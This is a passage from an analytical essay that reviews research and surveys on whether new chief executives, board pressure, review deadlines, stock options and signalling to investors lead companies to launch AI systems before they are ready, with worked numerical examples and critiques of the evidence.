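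A record of when the company first knew about the fault would also help. American medical-device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration the date they learned of a defect, and Mills says a recall starts about 90 days after that date on average. The regulator for consumer products doesn't collect this date, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a new leader found a problem or disclosed one that the predecessor had known about but not disclosed. The same information is missing for most AI systems.

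### What is known about AI adoption

No published study appears to have measured AI adoption before and after companies changed chief executives and compared it with adoption at similar companies that kept theirs. Existing research addresses related questions, and some of it is easily mistaken for an answer to this one.

Using patent data, Lou, Ma and Wu (2023) found in *Artificial Intelligence, CEO Turnover, and Directional Change in Firm Innovation* that companies that had already invested in AI were better at changing the direction of their innovation after a new chief executive arrived. A later paper from the same project, *Artificial Intelligence, CEO Turnover, and Exploration Orientation in Firm Innovation*, measures AI investment by the hiring of people with AI skills and finds that companies with more of it were more successful at exploring new fields after a succession. Both papers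 use AI investment to help explain what happens after a succession, but neither shows that succession causes companies to adopt AI. The 2023 paper does note that a new chief executive can direct more money to hiring people with AI skills.

Their account gives little reason to think that new leaders act hastily. According to a summary by USC Marshall, the business school where Lou works, new chief executives tend to favour familiar, low-risk projects and struggle with the amount of information they must absorb. Such a leader might well be slow to approve an untested system, although AI investment seems to help new chief executives overcome this caution.

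Another possible sign of a push for AI is the appointment of an executive to lead it. Schmitt (2024) reports that the number of organisations worldwide with a chief-level AI executive rose from 29 in 2022 to 258 in August 2026 (*Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite*, since updated with newer data). Schmitt also analysed what predicts a company's first such appointment in the United States, using data on 6,801 listed companies from 2016 to 2025 (48,882 firm-years, each being one company observed for one year).

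Larger companies were more likely to make an appointment. The odds were about five times as high for technology companies as for others, and about two and a half times as high for companies that already had a chief data or chief digital officer. These are associations after allowing for the other factors in the model, which do not include a recent change of chief executive, so the results neither support nor contradict the idea that new leaders push AI. They do suggest that earlier investment in data and digital work prepares companies for such an appointment, and a new leader could get the credit for preparation they inherited.

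Adding succession to the analysis would be worthwhile but might not settle the question, because the data contain only 70 first appointments of an AI executive. If one firm-year in five falls in a leader's early tenure and being new has no effect, about 14 of those appointments would happen under new leaders, though chance would often move that number by three or four. If new leaders were twice as likely to appoint an AI executive, the expected number would rise to about 23, which would stand out, but if they were 30% more likely, it would be about 17, which could not be distinguished from chance.

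Appointments are also a poor measure of deployment, because a company can hire an AI chief and launch nothing for a year, or launch a system without one. Nor does the title guarantee caution. Of the 141 appointment announcements that Schmitt examined, only 23% mentioned governance or risk, while 83% mentioned creating value. But announcements may leave out some of the job's duties, so they show what companies chose to emphasise and not necessarily what their AI executives do.

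Schmitt estimated that dedicated chief AI officers stay in post for a median of 37 months, and that about three-quarters are still there after two years. These estimates allow for the people who had not yet left, who made up most of the sample. Among those who had left, the median was 16 months, which would seem to confirm press reports that such jobs rarely last. A study of new chief executives and AI would also have to allow for incomplete records, because many leaders who took over in 2024 or 2025 have not yet had time to launch a system, let alone withdraw it.

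Better data on adoption now exist. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) identifies the fiscal year in which listed companies first adopted OpenAI's enterprise service and relates adoption to company characteristics. Companies with more accumulated research spending per employee were more likely to adopt, even outside technology and other research-heavy industries. The analysis includes no information about leaders, but the years in which listed companies changed leaders are public. Researchers could match those years to the adoption data and see whether adoption becomes more common after a new leader arrives.

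Testing whether new leaders change course faster requires a comparison with companies that kept their leaders. Yu and colleagues find that AI adoption among the largest American companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, so almost any group of companies would show more AI use after 2023 than before it, including those that changed leaders that year. If adoption rose from 5% to 20% at those companies, the increase would look like a large effect of new leadership even if adoption had risen just as much at other companies.

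### Newness or the person

Who a new leader is could matter more than the fact that they are new. Bai and Ringov (2024), in *Human Values Meet Artificial Intelligence*, studied companies in the S&P 1500 and found that politically conservative chief executives were less likely to adopt AI than liberal ones, which they attributed to a dislike of change and risk. If so, a succession could speed up AI adoption at one company and slow it down at another, depending on who replaces whom. The average effect might be close to zero even if each change of leader had a considerable effect.

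Age is hard to separate from newness because a new chief executive is often younger than the one who leaves. Spencer Stuart reports that new chief executives in large American companies are getting younger, probably because more are in the job for the first time. In *Do young CEOs matter for corporate digital transformation?*, Zou, Fu and colleagues analysed 2,829 listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2022 and found more digital transformation under younger leaders, after allowing for time in office. They attribute this partly to younger leaders' wish to build a reputation and partly to their greater tolerance of failure, both of which could also encourage them to launch AI early.

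The effect was small. They estimated only about 2% more digital transformation under a leader aged 45 than under one aged 50. They also measured transformation by counting words about digital technology in annual reports, so the result may partly reflect how younger leaders describe their companies. Still, if a study finds more AI adoption under new leaders but doesn't account for age, the difference could be due to the leaders' youth rather than their recent appointment.

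### When the board wanted AI all along

The hardest problem in studying succession is selection, because boards may choose a leader who will do what they already want. A board that has decided to move faster on AI, for example, may replace a cautious chief executive with a keen one. The board's decision would then have caused both the succession and any AI launch that followed, and the launch might have happened under the old leader too.

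Umoh (2026), in *Coca-Cola, Walmart, and Adobe CEO shakeups have one thing in common*, reports that James Quincey tied his decision to step down as Coca-Cola's chief executive partly to the company's next wave of growth, which he expected AI to drive. To adopt technology faster, Coca-Cola also created a chief digital officer post that reports directly to the incoming chief executive, Henrique Braun. If Coca-Cola now launches AI systems faster, the plan will have been in place before Braun started. According to NDTV's *AI Taking Down CEOs?*, Doug McMillon also named AI as a primary factor in his decision to leave Walmart. Departing leaders have reasons to prefer a flattering explanation, such as making way for a new era.

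Bryan Buck, managing partner of the search firm ON Partners, described a similar preference to Fortune, saying that boards now look for agility. The article describes a market that rewards speed, experimentation and fluency in AI but penalizes hype and overreach. Boards that hire on this basis may get leaders who launch quickly, but also leaders who can tell when a system isn't ready.

Suppose 100 companies have boards that are eager for AI and 100 have boards that are not. Over two years, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second launch an AI system, regardless of who is in charge. The eager boards replace 40 chief executives, and the others replace 10. Of the companies with new leaders, 52% would launch a system, compared with 36% of the rest, even though the change of leader had no effect.

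| | Companies | Launches | Share that launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New leader, eager board | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| New leader, other board | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All new leaders | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| Established leader, eager board | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Established leader, other board | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| All established leaders | 150 | 54 | 36% |

In this example, new leaders seem far more likely to launch (52% against 36%), although changing the leader has no effect. Researchers could remove this illusion by comparing companies with equally eager boards, but they can rarely observe what a board wanted before it appointed the new leader. Job advertisements for AI staff in the year before a succession might help, because if hiring was already speeding up, the new leader probably did not start it.

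Selection can also hide a real effect. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Turnover at the Top*, found that digital transformation made Chinese listed companies less likely to replace their chairman or chief executive. If AI has a similar effect, leaders who adopt it early will tend to keep their jobs, and many successions will happen at companies that have fallen behind. New leaders would then start with less AI in use, so a simple comparison with established leaders could make them look slow even if they were moving quickly.

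Successions that follow a sudden death or illness avoid part of the problem, because the board did not choose the timing. But the board still chooses the successor, and may appoint someone keener on AI. Such successions are also rare. In the December 2013 draft, Pan and colleagues identified only 130 among 5,420 successions, or 2.4%. At that rate, the 168 new chief executives whom Spencer Stuart counted in 2025 would include about four. Detecting even a fairly large effect on AI launches would take many years of such cases, or data from many more companies.

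## Do boards and deadlines push AI out too soon?

A board can press any chief executive to move faster on AI, so pressure from directors could cause premature launches even without a change of leader. In one 2026 survey, most chief executives said their boards were rushing. But the available surveys don't connect this pressure to particular launches. The best-known test of whether deadlines make decisions worse comes from drug regulation, and researchers disagree about the result.

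### What chief executives and directors report

*Split Decisions* (2026), a survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), covers 351 chief executives and 274 directors of companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Of the chief executives, 61% agreed that their board was rushing AI transformation, though only 7% agreed strongly, and about a fifth disagreed. More than half of the chief executives wanted directors to understand the gap between AI headlines and reality. One asked the board to "be more cautious and deliberate", while a director wanted the chief executive to "push the organization to be more aggressive in looking for opportunities".

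BCG suggests that fear of missing out explains part of the difference, because directors who were less confident in their knowledge of AI more often thought their company was moving too slowly. It has published very little evidence for this. The only chart on the point covers the 2% of directors, about five people, who called themselves "uncertain" about AI. Of these, probably two thought the pace was too slow (40%), two thought it was inconsistent (40%) and one thought it was right (20%). BCG gives no figures for more confident directors. It also gives conflicting figures for the share of chief executives who say that boards overestimate what AI can replace, with about a third in the text but 63% in a caption in the web version.

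Chief executives estimated that 35% of their performance evaluation depended on hitting targets for the return on AI investment, while directors put the share at 27%. BCG does not report pairing directors with chief executives from the same companies, so the gap may partly reflect different companies. If the gap is real, some leaders feel more pressure than their boards intend. But a target for returns gives a leader little reason to launch an unready system, because a system that fails earns no return. The risk of launching too early is greater when the board measures the return before the cost of errors has appeared.

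BCG's *The CEO Insomnia Index* (2026), a January survey of about 500 chief executives, suggests less pressure. Only 28% reported high or very high urgency from key stakeholders to get bottom-line value from AI within six months, though 42% did at larger companies. The executives also rated how stressful they expected eleven parts of the job to be, from 0 to 100. AI returns ranked ninth, with an average of 40.9, while meeting the board's expectations scored 62.1 and growth targets scored 73.8. Boards were the most stressful group they dealt with, but 94% said they were generally or fully aligned with their boards.

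Both results could be true. A board can rush the introduction of AI without expecting profit from it soon, which is arguably the worse combination because it rewards the launch itself. Pressure for growth and lower costs could also lead a company to launch AI without the board asking for it.

BCG explains the low figure by saying that companies have not yet fully built AI into the scorecards and reviews that decide a leader's near-term future. That is harder to reconcile with its other survey, in which directors said in March, two months after the January survey, that AI returns made up more than a quarter of the evaluation. It seems more likely that many respondents were guessing than that boards changed their methods so quickly. There is also little sign that pressure on chief executives in general is rising. BCG's *How Intense Is CEO Pressure Right Now?*, which repeated the January survey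 with 645 chief executives in June and July, found that average job stress had fallen from 66.7 to 64.2.

### Fear of dismissal

The claim that about four in five chief executives could lose their jobs over AI comes from Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software for building and managing AI systems. The Harris Poll surveyed 900 chief executives for it, all at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the text, 80% said their job would be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI failed, but the headline gives 78%. The release also gives both 62% and 67% for the share whose boards were pressing for measurable results from AI.

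Dataiku (2025) found that 74% of chief executives feared for their jobs, but it surveyed just over 500 of them in four countries. The 2026 survey covered eight countries, so the new ones could account for the rise. Among American chief executives, whose figures are easier to compare, 72% reported pressure from their board, up from 61%. BCG (2026) asked 640 chief executives whether their job stability depended on getting AI right, and only half said yes.

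These fears probably exceed the real risk. The 168 appointments Spencer Stuart counted in 2025 amount to about 11% of the companies in its index, and they include all replacements for leaders who retired or left voluntarily. A leader may still act on an exaggerated fear, but not necessarily by launching AI sooner. In Dataiku's 2026 survey, 65% of respondents worried more about investing too much in AI than too little, and 51% had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation, up from 37% a year earlier.

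Dataiku's figures on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, come closest to describing premature deployment. The share of chief executives confident about deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, yet 83% planned to have agents in full production in 2026. At least 52% must therefore have planned this without that confidence. However, these were only plans, and a chief executive's confidence is much weaker evidence of readiness than test results.

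Many such plans meet resistance lower in the organization. In a survey of 600 chief information officers, Dataiku (2026) found that 85% had seen AI projects delayed or stopped before production because nobody could adequately trace or explain what the system did. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* describes a survey of 1,667 senior executives in which 75% reported delays from governance, risk or compliance. A board that pushes for an early launch may therefore get a delayed project instead.

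These surveys all record perceptions, which self-interest can shape. A chief executive whose AI project disappoints would rather blame an impatient board than their own judgment, and a director may prefer to seem ambitious. The sponsors also benefit when executives think AI is urgent and hard to manage, because BCG advises companies on AI, and Dataiku and IBM sell AI software. The 61% figure is good evidence that many chief executives feel hurried, but not that 61% of boards cause premature launches. A company can move quickly and still test properly, and a board that seems hasty to a cautious leader may be right.

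An interview in *So… what are we doing with AI?* (Cassidy, 2026) suggests how pressure could lead to less testing. Ronan Harris, a regional president at Snap, Snapchat's parent company, said his peers were telling him that boards had gone from being interested in AI to being demanding. These peers had to show results without sacrificing their existing targets, and many did not know where to find the resources to experiment. A leader who gets a new demand but no extra money or staff has to cut something, and testing is easy to cut. Harris's account is secondhand, however, and he did not say that any of his peers had cut tests.

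### The departures at Adobe and Walmart

Shantanu Narayen, Adobe's longtime chief executive, announced in March 2026 that he was stepping down. Zillman, a reporter, infers that the decision was at least partly due to investors' impatience with Adobe's move to AI. Zillman cites a 25% fall in Adobe's share price since the start of the year and investors' poor opinion of its latest AI revenue, but does not quote Narayen or Adobe's board giving AI as the reason.

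Adobe's share price fell during a sell-off of companies that charge per user for software, whose products investors thought AI could replace. Investors may therefore have feared competition from AI rather than thought Adobe was slow to deploy it. Releasing unfinished AI features would have done little to calm that fear.

Doug McMillon named AI as a factor in his decision to step down as head of Walmart, and he called his successor, John Furner, "uniquely capable of leading the company through this next AI-driven transformation". By all accounts McMillon left on his own terms. His words are good evidence that AI mattered in the handover, but they don't show that Walmart's board thought he was too slow.

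Neither departure involved a known launch of an unready system. AI may have contributed to both changes of leader, which is the reverse of the usual claim that a new leader speeds up AI. Other chief executives may still hurry their own AI projects if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that Narayen lost his job over slow progress on AI.

### Why leaders copy their peers

A leader may have good personal reasons to follow competitors into AI, even when doing so is bad for the company. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, model two managers who decide one after the other whether to invest. Nobody, including the managers, knows whether either one is able. Able managers receive useful information about the investment, and the others receive noise. Because able managers tend to receive the same information, they also tend to make the same mistakes. Observers therefore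 judge managers by whether they made the same decision as well as by how the investment turned out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all leaders are able and that an AI system has a 50% chance of working. Able leaders judge it correctly 80% of the time and always agree with one another. The others are right half the time, by luck. If observers assume that each leader follows their own judgment, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the second leader is able:

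| What the second leader does | If the system works | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Launches after the first leader has launched | 65% | 46% |
| Launches after the first leader has declined | 53% | 13% |
| Declines after the first leader has launched | 13% | 53% |

The second leader's reputation starts at 50% and barely falls if they fail alongside a peer. It falls much further if they fail alone, because two able leaders would never have disagreed.

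Now suppose the second leader's own information is discouraging, but a competitor has already launched. The two opinions cancel out, so the system still has a 50% chance of working. The second leader launches, because copying the competitor gives an average reputation of about 56% and declining gives 33%. If success is worth 100 to the company and failure costs 150, as in the earlier launch decision, launching loses the company 25 on average.

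Observers may realise that the second leader would have launched whatever the evidence. They then learn nothing about that leader from a joint launch, and the leader's reputation stays at 50%. This is still better than the 33% it would fall to if the leader declined to launch and observers took the refusal as a sign of discouraging information.

The result depends on able leaders making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, copying and declining would both give an average reputation of about 45% in this example, so the reason to copy would disappear. Shared mistakes seem plausible with AI because executives watch the same suppliers' demonstrations and read the same consultants' reports. Tests on a company's own data are less likely to go wrong in the same way at every company, so a leader who can show the board such results should have less need to copy.

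Herding can also delay AI launches while most competitors wait, as in Zwiebel's model. Scharfstein and Stein do not explain why anyone launches first, but their model predicts that launches will come in waves.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

To find out whether time pressure lowers quality, researchers need records of when decisions were made and what went wrong later. Such records exist for drug regulation. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. Missing the target could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

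Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first examined the timing of the FDA's approvals of 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. After the law introduced review deadlines, approvals of priority drugs peaked in the sixth month of review, which had not happened before. A drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in that month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth.

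They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs from the deadline period, allowing for the year of submission, the disease, the drug's priority, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, a prominent safety notice on the label, were 3.27 times as high as for the rest. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. For example, if 5% of other drugs later needed a black-box warning, about 15% of those approved close to the deadline would.

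Carpenter and colleagues' explanation is that everyone can see a missed deadline and the penalty comes quickly, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. A chief executive who has promised the board a launch date faces a similar imbalance. Records of the FDA's advisory committees also suggested that the rush mainly affected the last stage of review, when the agency settles the label and the plan for managing risks. For an AI system, the equivalent work would be training staff, setting limits on use and preparing a fallback. An organisation could neglect this work even if it had tested the model well.

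The link with safety is disputed, however. When Carpenter published an earlier version of the finding in 2008, the FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing several warnings and issued a correction, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors were enough to reduce the ratio from nearly 5 to 1 to 3 to 1.

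In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also challenge the 2012 study. After correcting errors in the data and allowing for more differences between drugs, they found that the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Such comparisons can mislead if drugs with doubtful evidence take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often, but would have caused more safety problems under any timetable. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had its own decisions to defend, but that does not refute the criticism. However, a statistically insignificant result does not prove that deadlines are harmless, because serious safety problems are rare and a real effect would be hard to detect.

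The finding that approvals cluster before deadlines is better supported. An FDA official who criticised the 2008 study also said that the agency approved most new drugs at or just before the deadline. AI launches probably cluster in a similar way before board meetings, annual conferences and the end of the financial year. Whether those launches are worse is an open question. Researchers could compare how often companies roll back systems launched just before such dates and other systems of similar difficulty.

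Pressure of this kind could do more damage in a company than at the FDA, because a company's AI team, unlike the agency's reviewers, often judges its own product. The FDA also gained money for staff along with its deadlines, while a company that only sets a date gives its testers less time and no extra help. But a company can often correct an AI system within days of finding a fault, which limits the harm from some early launches. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even the FDA's deadlines may have done more good than harm by speeding up decisions.

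### Stock options and product recalls

A board can also make a risky launch attractive to its chief executive by paying in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose that price is $100, the same as the current share price, and a launch is equally likely to raise the share price to $120 or cut it to $70. Shareholders would lose an average of $5 a share. The chief executive, who decides whether to launch, would gain $20 per option if the launch succeeded and lose nothing if it failed, because options don't have to be used. That is an average gain of $10 per option.

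The link described earlier between option pay and product recalls, which is stronger under newer chief executives, comes from *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015). But a board that wants rapid growth may grant more options and also push for more new products, which would lead to more recalls even if the options had no effect. Mayo and colleagues found that new chief executives are more willing to recall products they inherited, so some of the extra recalls under newer leaders could reflect that willingness rather than careless decisions.

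The finding applies only partly to AI. Recalls mostly concern physical products that could injure someone, while many AI faults cause smaller losses that never lead to a public withdrawal. Options also reward an AI launch only if it raises the company's share price. But a cash bonus can have a similar effect if it falls to zero when the leader misses a target, no matter by how much. A leader about to miss a target for AI returns would then have little to lose by launching an unready system and hoping it works.

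## When is an AI launch a message to investors and other outsiders?

Investors, customers and job applicants can rarely inspect a company's AI systems, so they judge them largely by what the company announces and launches. A launch can therefore benefit a leader before the system has done any useful work. An announcement can too, and it costs less and carries no risk of giving customers wrong answers. Trying to impress outsiders leads to premature deployment only if they want to see the system itself, and most of the research is about announcements rather than launches.

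### What makes a signal credible

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described when a signal can separate strong senders from weak ones. Sending it must be harder or more expensive for the weak ones, by enough that copying the strong ones isn't worthwhile. A lavish launch event, however expensive, costs about as much for a poor AI system as for a good one, so the audience learns little from it about the system's quality.

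Suppose that half of all companies can run an AI system well, and that a company gains $50 million if investors think it is one of them. Putting a system in front of customers costs an able company $20 million and a weak one $70 million, because the weak one must also pay for errors and repairs. Able companies therefore launch, weak ones don't, and investors are right to take a launch as proof of ability. Mentioning AI in a speech costs almost nothing, so both kinds of company will do it and investors should learn nothing from it. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) applies Spence's reasoning to AI in this way. Outsiders find a company's algorithms, data and staff hard to assess, which lets weak companies copy the claims of strong ones.

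Enthusiasm for AI can make even a launch an unreliable signal. Suppose the value of being thought able rises to $80 million. Launching costs a weak company only $70 million, so some weak companies now launch. Each of their launches makes investors more doubtful of all launches, and weak companies stop once about one in seven of them has launched. At that point, a company that launches has a 7/8 chance of being able, so the launch is worth exactly $70 million, the same as a weak company's cost.

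Now suppose the leaders of weak companies count only half of that cost, or $35 million, because the trouble will come after they have left. Every weak company then launches. Investors learn nothing from a launch, but they still see a 50% chance that the company is able. That is worth $40 million, which is more than the cost the leader counts. A company that did not launch would stand out as weak. Signaling therefore does the most harm when a reputation for being good at AI is very valuable and the costs of failure arrive late.

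### Symbolic action and decoupling

Some management researchers doubt that leaders control as much as they appear to. Rindova and Srinivas (2017) quote Jeffrey Pfeffer's 1981 argument that management has to be studied on two levels. The first is the level of actions and results, where outside constraints and dependence on others largely determine what an organisation decides. The second is the symbolic level, where leaders make those decisions seem legitimate and rational through language and symbolic action, meaning action that mainly affects how people see an organisation rather than how it works.

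If Pfeffer is right, a new chief executive's AI speech may accompany a launch without causing it. For example, a supplier might adopt an AI ordering system because its largest customer insists on one, and its new chief executive might then present the system as part of a personal vision. Anyone who later looked for the reason for the launch would find the speech much more easily than the customer's demand.

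The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explain in *Institutionalized Organizations* why organisations adopt methods that may not help them. Once a society regards a technology as the proper way to do something, using it makes an organisation look "appropriate, rational, and modern", whether or not the technology is efficient. It also protects managers against charges of negligence. But the approved method often conflicts with getting the work done, so organisations let daily work differ from their formal arrangements, a practice known as decoupling. A bank might publish an AI strategy and appoint someone to lead it while its loan officers continue to decide as they did before.

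Decoupling limits the harm that an unready system can do, since nobody relies on it. However, Meyer and Rowan say that decoupled organisations rely on confidence and good faith and avoid inspection and evaluation, which would expose the gap between their stated policies and what they do. A system that exists mainly for show may therefore never get a proper test. A later leader who believes the official strategy could then put the system to real use after years of official approval, with very little evidence that it works.

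### Earlier fashions in management and technology

Two studies measured what companies and their leaders gained from following earlier management fashions. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies in the first half of the 1990s, when quality programmes, work teams and employee "empowerment" were popular. They counted press articles linking each company with these techniques. They also used other researchers' interviews to identify 36 companies that had seriously tried to introduce total quality management, a company-wide programme for reducing defects.

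Neither the publicity nor the real programmes improved profitability over three to five years. Both improved the company's reputation in *Fortune* magazine's annual survey of executives, directors and financial analysts, even after allowing for size, profits and earlier reputation. Companies that had introduced total quality management gained about 0.35 points on the magazine's ten-point scale, or 0.4 of a standard deviation, and press coverage added to the programme's effect. The financial analysts were as impressed as the executives. Ratings such as innovativeness and quality of management rose, but ratings of financial soundness, which are easier to check, did not.

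Chief executives also earned higher salaries and bonuses at companies associated with the fashions, whether through publicity or a real programme, but their long-term pay did not rise. Staw and Epstein suggest this is because long-term pay depends on results, while boards set salaries and bonuses partly according to their confidence in the leader. Directors may have taken the fashionable technique as a sign of a good leader. They did not seem to be rewarding the company's better reputation, because publicity still had an effect on pay after accounting for reputation.

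Information technology is a closer precedent for AI. Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, followed 109 large companies from 1994 to 2003 and eight technologies that were fashionable at some point, including e-commerce and software for managing customer relationships. When press articles linked a company to a rising technology 1% more often, its reputation score was 0.52% higher the next year and its chief executive's salary and bonus were about 0.27% higher. The gain in reputation appeared even at companies that had not invested in the technology.

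Companies that did invest also gained. Every extra $1 million spent on fashionable technology was associated with about $45,000 more in pay for the chief executive the following year, regardless of how the company performed. It was also associated with a reputation score 0.66 points higher. That rate can hold only for small differences in spending, since otherwise about $14 million would lift a company from the bottom of the scale to the top.

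| | Reputation | Chief executive's salary and bonus | Financial performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity about management techniques (Staw and Epstein) | Higher | Higher | No lasting change |
| Real total quality programme (Staw and Epstein) | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Publicity about fashionable technology (Wang) | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Real investment in fashionable technology (Wang) | Higher | Higher | Worse the next year, better by the third |

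The bottom row matters most for AI. Leaders who invested were rewarded in the same year that their companies' performance fell. The fall resembles the early dip in profitability that Yu and colleagues found with AI. But the companies' performance later improved, and most of the technologies became a normal part of their work. Wang contrasts these technologies with quality programmes, which many companies abandoned once they went out of fashion. A launch made partly for show can therefore still be a good investment, and a bad first year may be a normal part of learning a new system rather than evidence that it was not ready.

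Wang also found that companies gained no reputation from technologies whose popularity in the press had already peaked. This gives leaders a reason to hurry that is unrelated to competitors or profits, because a company that spends two years on careful testing could launch too late to gain any reputation. However, it is only a reason to seek publicity quickly, since companies gained reputation from press coverage even when they hadn't invested in the technology.

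Fashion and real need are also hard to separate. Abrahamson (1996) argues that managers follow management fashions partly to learn about techniques that could close a real gap in performance. A chief executive who adopts AI because it is fashionable may also have a call centre with more calls than its staff can answer.

### What investors reward in a new leader

New chief executives can gain especially from presenting their strategy publicly. In *Cheap talk?*, Whittington, Yakis-Douglas and Ahn (2016) studied such presentations by chief executives of companies listed in New York. Share prices rose by an average of 1.6% after a presentation, adjusted for market movements. The rise was 5.3% for new chief executives, 9.3% for those hired from another company in the same industry and 12.4% for those from outside the industry. Investors valued presentations more when they knew less about the leader.

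These gains came without a launch. The researchers left out companies that had announced a new product, an acquisition, earnings or other major news within a three-week period around the presentation, according to *How Strategy Talk Creates Value* in strategy+business. The 5.3% rise was worth about $450 million to the average company in the sample, which covered 2000 to 2010. Early presentations had the largest effect, but fewer than a quarter of new chief executives gave one in their first 100 days, and only about 40% in their first 200.

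Whittington and colleagues conclude that investors learn something valuable from these presentations. In Spence's terms, a presentation may be a credible signal because a leader who describes a plan in public will look bad if it comes to nothing. The leaders who chose to speak may also have had better plans than those who stayed silent, in which case a leader with a weak plan could not expect the same rise. Either way, an outsider can reassure investors in the first 100 days with a presentation. An AI launch in that time would be much harder to prepare and might add little.

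A presentation can still lead to a hasty launch if it includes a promise. Duke Fuqua's *The Power and Peril of CEO Promises* describes a study of ten years of earnings calls, which are quarterly calls with investors and analysts about a company's results. Chief executives made promises when they needed to prove their legitimacy and became vaguer when they faced uncertainty. Many new leaders need to prove themselves while knowing little about how well AI will work, so they have reasons both to promise and to stay vague. A leader who promises every customer an AI assistant by June, instead of saying that the company is "exploring AI", gives up the freedom to wait and sets a deadline without knowing whether the system will be ready.

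### AI talk and AI hiring

AI washing means overstating to outsiders how much AI an organisation uses, builds or invests in. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) measures it by comparing what companies said about AI with the people they employed. The sample covers 721 American listed companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to mid-2024, all of which had mentioned AI at least once. "AI talk" is how much executives discussed their company's own AI work in the prepared part of earnings calls. "AI walk" is the share of the company's jobs that involve AI, according to employees' online résumés.

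Companies that talked more about AI employed more people to work on it, mainly because large, established companies do more of both. When a company began to talk about AI more than usual, its AI hiring did not rise over the next two years, although it did before 2019. AI jobs predicted later AI patents and talk did not, which suggests that the hiring measure reflects real work on AI.

In a conference poster also titled *AI Washing*, Li gives a newer estimate of 246 cases up to mid-2022 in which a company talked about its AI plans and then went two years without hiring anyone to work on AI. Smaller companies were more likely to do this, and the cases were concentrated in manufacturing.

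A company that talks about AI without hiring AI specialists may still deploy it. It may plan to build its own system, find that buying one is cheaper, and never need the specialists. Li's measure counts only AI that companies develop themselves, and many of the 246 two-year periods run past the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which buying became much easier. Some of these companies may therefore have given customers a supplier's chatbot without employing anyone who could test it. That would be premature deployment, but it would look the same in Li's data as doing nothing.

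Investors rewarded talk about AI at first. When AI talk was one standard deviation higher, share prices rose by an extra 0.2% in the three days around the earnings announcement, or $20 million for a company worth $10 billion. AI hiring had no immediate effect on share prices. The 0.2% gain is small compared with the 5.3% for new chief executives' strategy presentations, but those presentations cover a company's whole future.

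Li then tested whether chief executives talk about AI more when they have more to gain from a higher share price. The test uses "delta", the dollar change in the value of a chief executive's shares and options when the company's share price rises by 1%. After ChatGPT's release, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more at companies in the top fifth for delta than at those in the bottom fifth, but AI hiring rose by less than 0.1 standard deviations more. The two groups had shown no such difference before the release. Delta tends to be high at large companies, which may have had other reasons to talk more about ChatGPT, but those reasons would not explain why their hiring did not keep pace with their talk.

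The pattern before share offerings looks more calculated. When a listed company was about to sell new shares within a week of an earnings call, its executives talked much more about AI, but the company employed no more people to work on it. Investors also rewarded talk of AI roughly seven times as much as at other times. Some of these companies may have wanted the money for AI, in which case hiring would come later. But a leader who needs a high share price next week cannot build and test a system by then, so talk is the only practical way to send investors a signal.

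Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, examined pressure from competitors. Ju ranked companies from one to ten against their peers, once by how much they discussed AI investments they had already made and once by the share of their employees with AI skills. The difference between the two ranks shows whether a company overstates or understates its AI investment. Ju calls understatement "AI hushing", which a company might do to avoid giving useful information to its rivals.

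Overstatement was the more common response to pressure. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' research spending, relative to the company's own, raised the difference by about 0.8 of a rank. To check that the pressure came first, Ju used tax credits that encouraged research by competitors in other states but did not directly affect the company, and the result held. The effect was stronger among both leaders and laggards in AI investment.

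Pressure from competitors also increased real investment, but by less than it increased disclosure. Ju also suggests that managers may excuse an exaggeration to themselves by thinking it will attract the capital they need to catch up and make the claim true. A manager who reasons this way then has to deliver the system quickly. However, Ju's evidence covers investment and disclosure, and does not show whether companies under pressure launched systems too early.

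### How long the reward lasts

A leader has less reason to exaggerate if investors soon find out. In Li's newer estimates, the gain from AI talk became a loss of 1.9% within a year, while each standard deviation increase in AI staff was associated with returns 9.3% higher after twelve months. In the July 2025 version of the study, talk was still associated with higher returns a year later, and investors penalised only companies that did not follow their talk with hiring. That version measured talk about current AI work and the newer one measures talk about plans, which may explain the difference. Fast-growing companies tend to hire more people of every kind, so the 9.3% is probably not all due to AI.

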